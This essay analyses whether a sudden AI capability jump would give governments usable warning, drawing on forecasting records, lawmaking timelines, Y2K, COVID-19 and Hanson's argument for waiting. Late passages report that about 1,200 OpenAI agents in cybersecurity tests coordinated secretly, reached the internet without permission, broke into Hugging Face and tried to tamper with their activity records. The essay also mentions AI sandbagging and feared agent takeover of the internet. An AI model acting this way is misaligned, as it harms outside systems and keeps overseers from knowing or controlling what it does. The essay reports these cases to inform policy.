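Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early indicator of a rapid rise in capability. They think the leading companies can track it best, and that inferring it from indirect signs, as outsiders might have to, would be far less reliable. But a company that published its measurements if its competitors did not might help them or invite regulation, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to publish.

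A large jump would be difficult to keep completely secret, as Mills's two dozen sources show, but leaks are a poor substitute for disclosure. An official who reads that anonymous employees are frightened learns that something may be wrong but not how capable the model is, and would find it hard to justify an emergency measure on that basis.

### Smoke under the door

People can see a warning sign and still not treat it as one. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a textbook hosted by CNM, a college in New Mexico, the experimenters waited a few minutes, then let in white smoke through a vent until it filled the room, watching through a one-way mirror.

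| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75 per cent |
| Three students | 3 groups out of 8 |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 per cent |

If three students had each behaved as they would have alone, at least one of them would have reported the smoke 98 per cent of the time. In the actual groups, someone reported it 38 per cent of the time. Eight groups is a small sample, but the difference is very large.

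The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Each student tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and takes their calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this to AI. He observes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave when they hear one because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody will look foolish for walking out. He predicts that there will be many signs of approaching human-level AI, but that no event short of human-level AI itself will make everyone agree that it is close and that it is acceptable to act.

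He expects the warning signs to remain open to dispute, for several reasons. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised the first one. People outside the leading team know even less, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from headlines about Hiroshima.

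Researchers also tend to judge how far off the transition is by how hard their work feels, but work at the frontier always feels hard because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy. In 2017 Yudkowsky estimated that a graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

Finally, people can explain away any milestone. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about AI, but also that a machine could play chess brilliantly without much general intelligence. After any later success, a sceptic can say, sometimes correctly, that the task was easier than it looked.

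Yudkowsky once questioned a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that human-level AI was very distant. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, one of which was a robot putting away clean dishes without breaking them. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future had not come from any detailed model of progress.

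Forecasters can fail to predict a breakthrough without making any mistake. A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up. If the last idea needed for human-level AI has a one-in-twenty chance of turning up each year, a rational forecaster will correctly say "about 20 years" every year until it arrives, so the forecasts will give no warning.

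### Concern that builds up slowly

Grace (2021), the lead researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that embarrassment makes groups too slow to respond to danger, but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem even for fires. She describes a rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing, and the person surrounded by actors still stayed in the room. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. An alarm had sounded for four minutes, although Grace isn't sure whether it sounded early enough to help.

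In her account, people usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence and discussion slowly build up and a few people are willing to look silly. If nobody is really waiting for an alarm, the lack of one matters less. The practical task is to speed up this process, for example with objective measurements that cautious people can point to. Someone who checks for a fire after merely smelling smoke may seem nervous, but an alarm makes checking seem sensible.

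Yudkowsky and Grace disagree mainly about whether people's views can shift substantially before human-level AI arrives. If they can, a transition that takes several years might leave enough time for concern to grow. If the transition were sudden, concern would have to grow beforehand, because the process Grace describes takes time even when it works well.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters are supposed to turn early signs into warnings a government can use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting political events) underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

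| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32 per cent (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23 per cent (Todd) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80 per cent of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
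| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

AI did what the last forecast described less than two years after the researchers made it, about 28 years earlier than they had predicted. Todd himself had given a 7 per cent chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

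He attributes part of his error to reading progress on the wrong scale. If a score doubles every four months, it goes from 2 to 4 per cent, then to 8, 16, 32 and 64. Someone who sees the first rise and expects two more points every four months will predict 12 per cent after twenty months, when the actual score will be 64. The rise will feel sudden to that forecaster even though the score doubled at a steady rate throughout.

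Most of the forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on total output and employment by now. The misses in the table are also less independent than they look. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. If others did the same, much of the table records a single mistake. The table is good evidence that forecasters can miss an acceleration, but it doesn't show that they will always underestimate progress.

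Company leaders' forecasts came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a listener would have done well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. But company leaders profit when people believe their products are about to transform the world, so a careful regulator had good reason to discount what they said.

Experts' survey answers can vary widely with the wording of the question and from one survey to the next. Yudkowsky describes a survey in which some researchers said that machines would probably be able to do every occupation in 121 years, while others, asked almost the same question about every task, said 44 years. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date that AI researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between surveys in 2022 and 2023, to 2047. The expected wait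 fell from 38 years to 24 in one year. An education ministry with a 30-year plan would have had enough time under the first estimate but been six years short under the second.

Better forecasts may soon be easy to get. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals still beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

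AI forecasting would help most with officials who can't afford a team of experts. It may help less with a sudden transition because, as Alexander says, nobody yet knows how far AI's forecasting skill extends to unusual questions. An official who fears that AI systems might hide their abilities would also have reason to hesitate before relying on one to predict when AI will become dangerous.

### Whether people act on the signs

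In September 2026, a week after the Millennium Prize result, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier, he and his most sceptical colleagues would have said that AI would not take over the world without warning. They would have said that people would first see AI agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and then see AI solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even a Millennium Prize problem, and that this would be the time to panic.

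Aaronson thinks these things have now happened, and that he should therefore do what he once said he would. He complains about people who respond to each AI achievement by denying it was ever the test and naming something AI hasn't yet done. He also says that Yudkowsky was right and he himself was wrong about what the greatest challenge of their lifetimes would be.

Aaronson's essay is evidence against the claim that there would be no sign, since sceptics named their signs in advance and then saw them. It also supports Yudkowsky's prediction that no sign would settle the argument. But Aaronson is one computer scientist recalling a general attitude rather than quoting a written list, so other sceptics can reasonably deny that they ever agreed to those signs.

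Aaronson's change of mind fits Grace's account, since no single event caused it. He describes rumblings that began a decade earlier with AlphaGo, grew louder with language models and coding agents, and were loudest in the summer and autumn of 2026.

People who follow AI less closely may miss much of that build-up. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them to spectators at a racetrack who see only a flash whether a car passes at 150 miles an hour or 400. If they can't tell a sudden jump from steady progress, they have little reason to press their governments to act.

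Even people who are convinced may not act. A person can believe that AI might end humanity and still vote based on the price of food. Three American states have passed disclosure laws, but by early December 2026 Congress had only proposals before it. The companies, which see the signs first, have taken some precautions. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Several employees still feared that executives would put profit first.

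Yudkowsky argues that an institution incompetent enough to ignore one clear warning will usually mishandle the next one too. This "law of continued failure" is too pessimistic as a general rule. The STOC committee, for example, took months to change how a whole field publishes. But it could see the extra papers arriving and had the authority to change its own rules. A legislature deciding about AI has to rely on other people's measurements and get hundreds of members to agree.

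He also offers a test for anyone who says that the evidence is still too uncertain to act on. Someone who sees an even chance of human-level AI within ten years can imagine that everyone else shares that estimate and agrees on the right policy. If they would then support the policy without hesitation, they had been waiting for others to agree rather than doubting the evidence, because the probability is the same in both cases. The one good exception is a policy that works only if others join in, such as an international agreement.

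### What would make a warning more useful

"No warning" can therefore mean that no signal exists, that the people who need the signal can't get it, or that they get it and don't respond. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a complete lack of signals is the least likely of these, though there may well be no signal of when the transition will happen. Access to the signals is partial and late, and the response to them has been the weakest point so far.

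The lack of a warning signal is a reason to develop better ways to measure what AI systems can do, including tests for whether they are deliberately underperforming. Research might still never show when a transition will come, and people would then have to prepare without knowing the date, as San Francisco does for earthquakes.

If the signal exists but stays inside a company, a government needs frequent access to the company's figures, and more research on measurement will not help it much. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities appear in the late 2020s. An inspector who visited Anthropic every March would have missed the whole rise from 1 to 26 per cent in the share of research left largely to AI, and would not have returned until seven months after it ended.

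A government that already has the evidence but is not acting on it could decide in advance which signs would make it act, because better tests or faster disclosure will do little to help. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should stop assuming a long wait if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A published trigger like this would work partly like a fire alarm, because everyone would know what it meant and officials could respond without looking panicky. It would also be harder to explain away, since people would have agreed on it while the event was still hypothetical.

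A trigger can still fail, as the restaurant fire shows. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people leave buildings when an alarm sounds largely because schools drilled them to do it. Governments that set triggers for AI would probably need to rehearse their responses too.

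## How much preparation a given warning time allows

Drills make people respond faster, but even a well-rehearsed response takes time, and a warning helps only if it leaves enough. A measure will be ready only if

warning time > time to recognise + time to decide + time to carry out

Suppose a health ministry learns that in 12 months cheap AI tools will let criminals break into most hospital computers. Its experts take 3 months to confirm the warning, ministers take 4 to agree on new defences and fund them, and hospitals take 12 to install them. That adds up to 19 months, so the defences will be 7 months late.

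Speeding up only one step would not have been enough. The defences would still have been 4 months late if the experts had confirmed the warning instantly, 3 months late if ministers had agreed in advance how to respond to such a warning, and 1 month late if hospitals had already done half the installation. With both the advance agreement and the half-finished installation, the response would have taken 9 months, leaving 3 months to spare.

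Finishing late matters more for some measures than for others. Each hospital that installs the defences becomes safer even if the rest haven't finished, but a flood wall with a wide gap protects hardly anyone.

In practice the ministry wouldn't know how much warning it would get. If every warning time from zero to 24 months were equally likely, a response that takes 19 months to prepare would have a 21 per cent chance of being ready in time, and one that takes 9 months would have a 63 per cent chance.

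### How long laws, rules and treaties take

Four months would be very quick for a new law. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more strictly the more harm they could do. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
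| Council and Parliament reach agreement | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on some uses of AI apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products apply | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

The Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval 37 months after the law was proposed. Companies and regulators then got another 42 to 50 months to prepare for its rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Faster lawmaking could therefore have saved less than half of the total time.

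AI changed a great deal in the meantime. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal. The proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which falls between the last two dates in the table.

The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products a year later. The EU postponed both, partly so that companies would have the necessary technical standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 and that the final text appeared eight months later, on 24 July 2026. The same law bans AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes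 of people without their consent, and that ban took effect on 2 December, about thirteen months after the Commission's proposal. So the EU can act in about a year when a measure is narrow and a deadline is close, but a response to a sudden AI transition would probably be broader and more contentious.

American agencies can make rules under existing laws without waiting for Congress, but this can also take years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen found economically significant rules took about 2.5 years on average, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examined 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly fourteen, although GAO warned that its sample did not represent all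 rules.

The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that a few slow cases have made rulemaking seem slower than it is. It reports that rules took a median of 401 days and that 46 per cent took less than a year. Cato and Public Citizen disagree partly because they start counting at different points. Public Citizen starts when an agency first lists a rule on its published agenda, whereas Cato starts at the first official notice, by which time officials may have been working on the rule for a year or more. The earlier start is more relevant for anyone facing a threat, though it still leaves out the time before the agency noticed the problem.

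Agencies can move much faster in an emergency. According to GAO, they may skip advance notice and public comment if they have "good cause", for example during a natural disaster. Its 2026 report, also called *Federal Rulemaking*, shows that agencies issued 45 major rules without prior notice in 2020, 38 of them about COVID-19. The average from 2013 to 2019 was about six a year. In 2012, GAO found that agencies often asked for comments after issuing such rules and frequently changed them in response, so the emergency route can delay consultation without eliminating it. But an agency can use this route only where it already has legal authority.

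Treaties can take the longest. The UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* traces the talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Countries agreed in 2013 to start discussing these weapons. The official expert group first met in 2017, and the meetings listed from then until 2023 total 62 days. In November 2026, the member states gave the group two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks may therefore produce a non-binding text 15 years after countries agreed to hold them.

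More warning would not necessarily have helped. The talks work by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a decision indefinitely, however much warning there is. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, but the United States and Russia were among those opposed.

Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking. They estimate that AI research could be going ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation. If the EU proposed a law on the day full automation was reached and moved as fast as it did on the AI Act, negotiators would be little more than halfway to an agreement by that point.

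### Sudden changes can come with a date

The time people have to prepare for a change depends on how early they learn of it, which is separate from how quickly it happens. Both fast and slow changes have sometimes come with ample warning and sometimes with little.

| Case | How fast it arrives | What people know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 computer problem | At midnight | The exact date, decades ahead |
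| Earthquake | Within seconds | How often to expect one, but not when |
| Sea-level rise | Over decades | The direction and rough pace |
| Asbestos disease | Decades after exposure | For a long time, very little |

Knowing how often earthquakes happen is useful even though nobody can predict when the next one will come. The US Geological Survey estimated a 72 per cent chance of a magnitude 6.7 or larger earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area in the thirty years from 2014, which is about 4 per cent a year if the chance stays constant. A city can use that figure to decide how much to spend on strengthening its bridges. There are no earlier AI transitions to count, so any annual probability for one is far more speculative.

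Even a few seconds of warning can be enough if people have automated every step of the response. When a huge earthquake struck off Japan in March 2011, sensors cut the power to the high-speed trains, which began braking before the strongest shaking reached them. No train carrying passengers derailed. Engineers had recognised the danger and decided on the response years earlier, so nobody had to do either during the earthquake.

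Sea levels rise slowly enough that even slow institutions have time to adapt. After the North Sea flood of 1953, London took 29 years to get a working flood barrier. At the recent rate of about 4 millimetres a year, the sea rises about 12 centimetres in that time.

A gradual change can also leave people unprepared if they recognize the danger late, as happened with asbestos. British factory inspectors reported as early as 1898 that asbestos dust was harmful, but doctors took decades to establish how dangerous it was, partly because the cancers it causes usually appear 20 to 50 years after exposure. Britain did not ban the last type until 1999.

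A sudden AI transition could resemble either of the first two cases. If a company announced that it would release a far more capable system on a fixed date, governments could prepare as they did for the year 2000. If the date depended on an unexpected discovery, they would have to prepare as San Francisco does for earthquakes.

### Repairing computers before the year 2000

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save expensive memory. On 1 January 2000, a program using these dates might read "00" as 1900, so it could treat a one-year-old loan as 99 years overdue or a pensioner as not yet born.

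The computer scientist Bob Bemer published a warning about the year 2000 computer problem in 1971. Few managers acted, since most expected to replace their programs long before 2000. The problem became widely known only after the consultant Peter de Jager described it in the magazine *Computerworld* in September 1993, a little over six years before the deadline. In February 1998, President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American response. That October, Congress passed a law limiting companies' legal liability for information they shared about repairs, to encourage them to share it. Federal agencies had to repair their most important systems by the end of March 1999, which left nine months for testing and late repairs.

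The American government had a coordinating body for less than two of the 28 years after Bemer's warning. That was enough because the deadline was fixed, the fault was easy to explain, and each organisation could repair its own software without waiting for others to agree. The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on the problem.

Very little went wrong on the day. The Pentagon temporarily could not process pictures from some spy satellites. Later that year, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield found that its computer had miscalculated pregnant women's ages and had given more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

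People still disagree about whether the repair was worth the money, since few failures could mean either that the preparation worked or that the alarm was false. Italy and several other countries prepared much less and also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, but it does not prove that the spending was wasteful, because some of those countries depended less on computers or benefited from repairs that software companies had made for everyone.

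### The first months of COVID-19

The world had much less warning of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, the authorities in Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that it was spreading between people. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Britain began its first lockdown on 23 March, about ten weeks after the genome was published.

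South Korea and the United States both detected their first cases of COVID-19 around 20 January 2020, but South Korea was better prepared to test. It had too few tests during a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and afterwards changed its laws so that regulators could authorise new tests quickly in an emergency. Officials met test manufacturers on 27 January and authorised the first commercial test on 4 February. By mid-March, South Korean laboratories had tested more than 250,000 people.

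In the United States, the test that the Centers for Disease Control sent out in early February did not work properly in many laboratories. Regulators did not make it easier for other laboratories to use their own tests until 29 February, 25 days after South Korea's authorisation. If infections double every three days, they increase about 320-fold in 25 days.

By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 900 people in South Korea and more than 350,000 in the United States, which has about six times the population. Testing explains only part of the difference, because South Korea also traced contacts more thoroughly and its people widely wore masks. But South Korea had already recognised some of the danger and decided part of its response before the virus existed.

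Short delays did great harm elsewhere too. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry reported in 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, or 48 per cent of the total. The figure depends on the model, but when a threat grows exponentially, the last week of delay does much more harm than the first.

Designing the vaccines took far less time than testing and manufacturing them. Moderna and American government scientists settled on a design by 13 January, two days after the genome appeared, so designing it faster would have saved almost no time. The first volunteer received that vaccine on 16 March, and the first patient outside a trial received a different one, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 8 December. That was extraordinarily fast, partly because governments paid companies to start manufacturing before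 anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Overlapping the steps in this way saved months.

Ten weeks' notice was enough to authorise and make tests but far too short for a vaccine, which took 47 weeks. Warning of a threat from AI could likewise be long enough to prepare some defences but not others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. In cybersecurity, by contrast, AI might speed up the defence almost as much as the attack.

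### Acting early or waiting for proof

A government that waits to see whether a threat is real avoids the risk of spending money on one that never arrives, but by the time it acts, its protection may be less effective.

Suppose a threat would cause a loss of 500, in millions of pounds for example, and has a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Protection costs 10. It averts 80 per cent of the loss if the government starts now, but only 20 per cent if it waits for proof. The expected costs are

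act early: 10 + 0.05 × (0.2 × 500) = 15

wait: 0.05 × (10 + 0.8 × 500) = 20.5

Acting early is better even though there is a 95 per cent chance the protection won't be needed. It is also better than doing nothing, which leads to an average loss of 25.

The result depends on the values assumed. With everything else unchanged, waiting is better if protection costs more than about 15.8. At a cost of 10, waiting is also better if the probability of the threat is below about 3.2 per cent.

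In this calculation, warning time determines how effective late protection is. If proof arrived early enough for late protection to avert the full 80 per cent, waiting would cost only 5.5. The two policies cost the same when late protection averts 42 per cent of the loss. A government could therefore reasonably wait to buy something it can install in a month, but start early on something that takes five years, even if both protect against the same threat.

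The calculation leaves out a lot. If the loss were human extinction, no sum of money would represent it very well, and someone averse to large risks would pay more than the expected value to avoid them. But early action might also do harm, for example by delaying a useful drug.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson makes the best-known argument for postponing most work on the risks of AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argues that people will know more about the problem later and can save their resources until then. He imagines asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had no idea what to work on, and any field of experts they founded would have been useless for centuries.

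Hanson adds in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that money invested now would pay for much more analysis later. At a real return of 5 per cent, it would grow to about 2.7 times its value in twenty years but by only about a tenth in two years, so this reason for waiting is much weaker if the transition is near.

Hanson accepts, as an exception, that people would have to prepare beforehand if AI could arrive fully formed, at an unpredictable time, and be impossible to influence afterwards. If the average wait were two hundred years and every year were equally likely, the chance of its arriving next year would be half a per cent, which he considers high enough to justify doing something. But he thinks such a jump is unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements.

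Hanson's *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) limits the exception to a case where one small team's system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Otherwise, he expects law, competition and politics to restrain AI systems roughly as they restrain companies and armies, which are already more capable than any individual. That exception is narrower than a wall. If every leading developer's systems improved enormously in the same month, no single team would dominate, but institutions would still have no time to respond.

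Suppose late protection averts 20 per cent of the loss in a sudden takeoff but 80 per cent in a gradual one. Waiting then costs 20.5 in the sudden case and 5.5 in the gradual one, while acting early costs 15 in both. Acting early is better only if the chance of a sudden takeoff is above 63 per cent. At one in three, roughly the chance Christiano gives a fast takeoff, waiting costs 10.5 on average, so Hanson's advice to wait is right for this measure.

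But waiting is the wrong choice for a cheaper measure. If the same protection cost 2 instead of 10, acting early would cost 7 and waiting about 10.1. At a one-in-three chance of a sudden takeoff, acting early is better for any measure that costs less than about 5.3. Someone who thinks a sudden takeoff is fairly unlikely should still make the cheaper preparations now.

The calculation also favors Hanson's position by assuming that a gradual takeoff leaves enough time for late protection to work fully. A two-year takeoff would be gradual compared with an overnight one, but it would end before the average economically significant American rule was finished. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson's 2017 essay, also argues that a sudden takeoff is not the only reason to act soon. Hanson himself says that if a field of experts takes a certain number of years to build,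 the time to build it is about that many years before it is needed. By that standard, how long the preparations take matters as much as how sudden the change is.

Some of Hanson's factual assumptions are out of date. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and in 2022 he wrote that no current system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". Chan and colleagues report that in 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is the kind of concrete example Hanson wanted to wait for, even though it was not a coup. His general argument for waiting may still be sound, but it now gives much less reason to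 wait any longer.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a more general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. The commissioners would have focused on reducing dust, even though the car's future was far easier to shape then than it is today.

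The AI Act ran into the same problem when its drafters failed to anticipate how important general-purpose models would be. Asbestos shows the other half of the dilemma, because by the time doctors understood the danger, builders had already put it in many homes and schools. It still kills people decades after they were exposed.

With most technologies, there is a period when people have seen some of the harm and can still correct it without too much difficulty. An all-at-once AI transition could eliminate that period. If AI became far more capable in a week, its effects might be unforeseeable at the start of the week and very hard to reverse by the end.

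Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. A government that isn't sure what it will need could train inspectors who can move from one kind of AI system to another, and give new rules an expiry date. It should be more reluctant to build an expensive system that is useful only if one forecast comes true. This advice is harder to follow for measures that work only if they are permanent, such as a treaty that countries can't leave when it becomes inconvenient.

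### What false alarms cost

In the example of a threat with a 5 per cent chance, a government that always acted early would prepare 19 times out of 20 for something that never happened. Over twenty such threats, it would still expect a lower total cost, 300 against 410 for waiting. But voters would see nineteen apparently wasted programmes, and they might not recognise the one that succeeded as a success.

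False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. Hanson worries that if many people raise the alarm about AI too soon, the public will learn to dismiss such fears before the danger is acute. Suppose past false alarms halved the number of people who cooperated, so that early protection averted 40 per cent of the loss instead of 80. Acting early would then cost 25, the same as doing nothing and more than waiting.

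The American swine flu programme of 1976 is a well-known example. In February a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new flu strain that experts feared might resemble the deadly influenza of 1918. On 24 March President Ford announced that the government would try to vaccinate the whole country, and vaccinations began on 1 October. This was impressively fast, and the vaccine was ready before the winter in which officials expected the pandemic.

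The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare form of paralysis in about one person in 100,000. The policy scholars Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision. The government could have manufactured the vaccine and then waited to see whether the virus spread. Officials had reasonably worried that if they waited, influenza would spread faster than they could vaccinate people, but they did not decide in advance what evidence would make them stop.

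Splitting a decision in this way can reduce the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the government spends 3 of the 10 now on the slowest part of the protection and the other 7 only if the threat proves real. If this raises the share of the loss that late protection averts from 20 to 60 per cent, the expected cost is

3 + 0.05 × (7 + 0.4 × 500) = 13.35

That is less than either acting fully at once or waiting. If the threat never appears, the government has wasted 3 instead of 10. It has probably also lost less trust, because it stored a vaccine without asking anything of the public.

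## Slowing the transition, and preparing for one that cannot be slowed

When a change is expected before anyone can be ready for it, people can also try to delay it or make it arrive in stages. By late 2026, some AI companies were asking for this. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals for limits on their own industry within hours of each other.

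Some proposals aim to give people time to adjust, earlier warning, or both. Other preparations would be useful even if the transition happened overnight and without warning.

### Releasing AI in small steps

OpenAI argued for gradual deployment in a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. It proposed to release a series of increasingly powerful systems rather than work in private until it had a very powerful one. OpenAI argued that this would let people find out what the systems did well and badly, let the economy adapt, and give governments time to write rules. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes the same reasoning and adds that wide use would expose the technology's flaws quickly.

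Suppose a company makes its best system 16 times as capable over two years. If it releases a new version every three months, each is about 40 per cent more capable than the last. If it releases one version at the end, the public gets the whole 16-fold increase in a day.

Gradual deployment starts the adjustment earlier, but it may also make the transition end sooner, because each release earns money for the next system and shows competitors what is possible. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is releasing a product to help society adapt or to make money. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

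Gradual deployment also works only if the public models stay close to the company's internal ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still supported the idea in August 2026, saying that "Society and the model will evolve together" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). But OpenAI was by then adding conditions to its releases. Five days earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had tied the speed of development to new safeguards, citing the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking.

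OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic has at times gone further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

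These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the original plan, because while a company spends months making a model safe for the public, only its own staff are getting used to it.

### The time before a capability spreads

Once one company has built an AI system with a dangerous ability, others can eventually reproduce it for much less money. In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, called the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She argued that governments should use it to strengthen defences, since they can't expect to permanently stop the ability from spreading.

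The length of the buffer depends on how fast costs fall. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability was falling about threefold a year, and the cost of running one about tenfold. At those rates, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $37 million three years later. An attack that needed $100,000 of AI use would need $1,000 after two years, which many more criminals could afford.

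The buffer can also be much shorter. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, were only four months behind the best closed ones. That is enough time to fix a lot of software but not to build a vaccine factory.

Defenders also have to know that the buffer has begun. If criminals will get an ability a year after the first company does, but the company tells nobody for nine months, defenders have three months left to prepare. Toner's proposal therefore depends on early disclosure as much as on slow spread.

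### A wait between one model and the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the creation of new capabilities as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argued that AI's growing role in building its successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him, and he feared that a swarm of agents with similar aims but greater abilities might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

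Amodei saw little point in the pause that some people proposed in 2023, because he didn't know what researchers would do with the extra time. Models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

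*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would provide some of that time. Its most unusual element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any model significantly more capable than earlier ones. During the wait, a company could not use the model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

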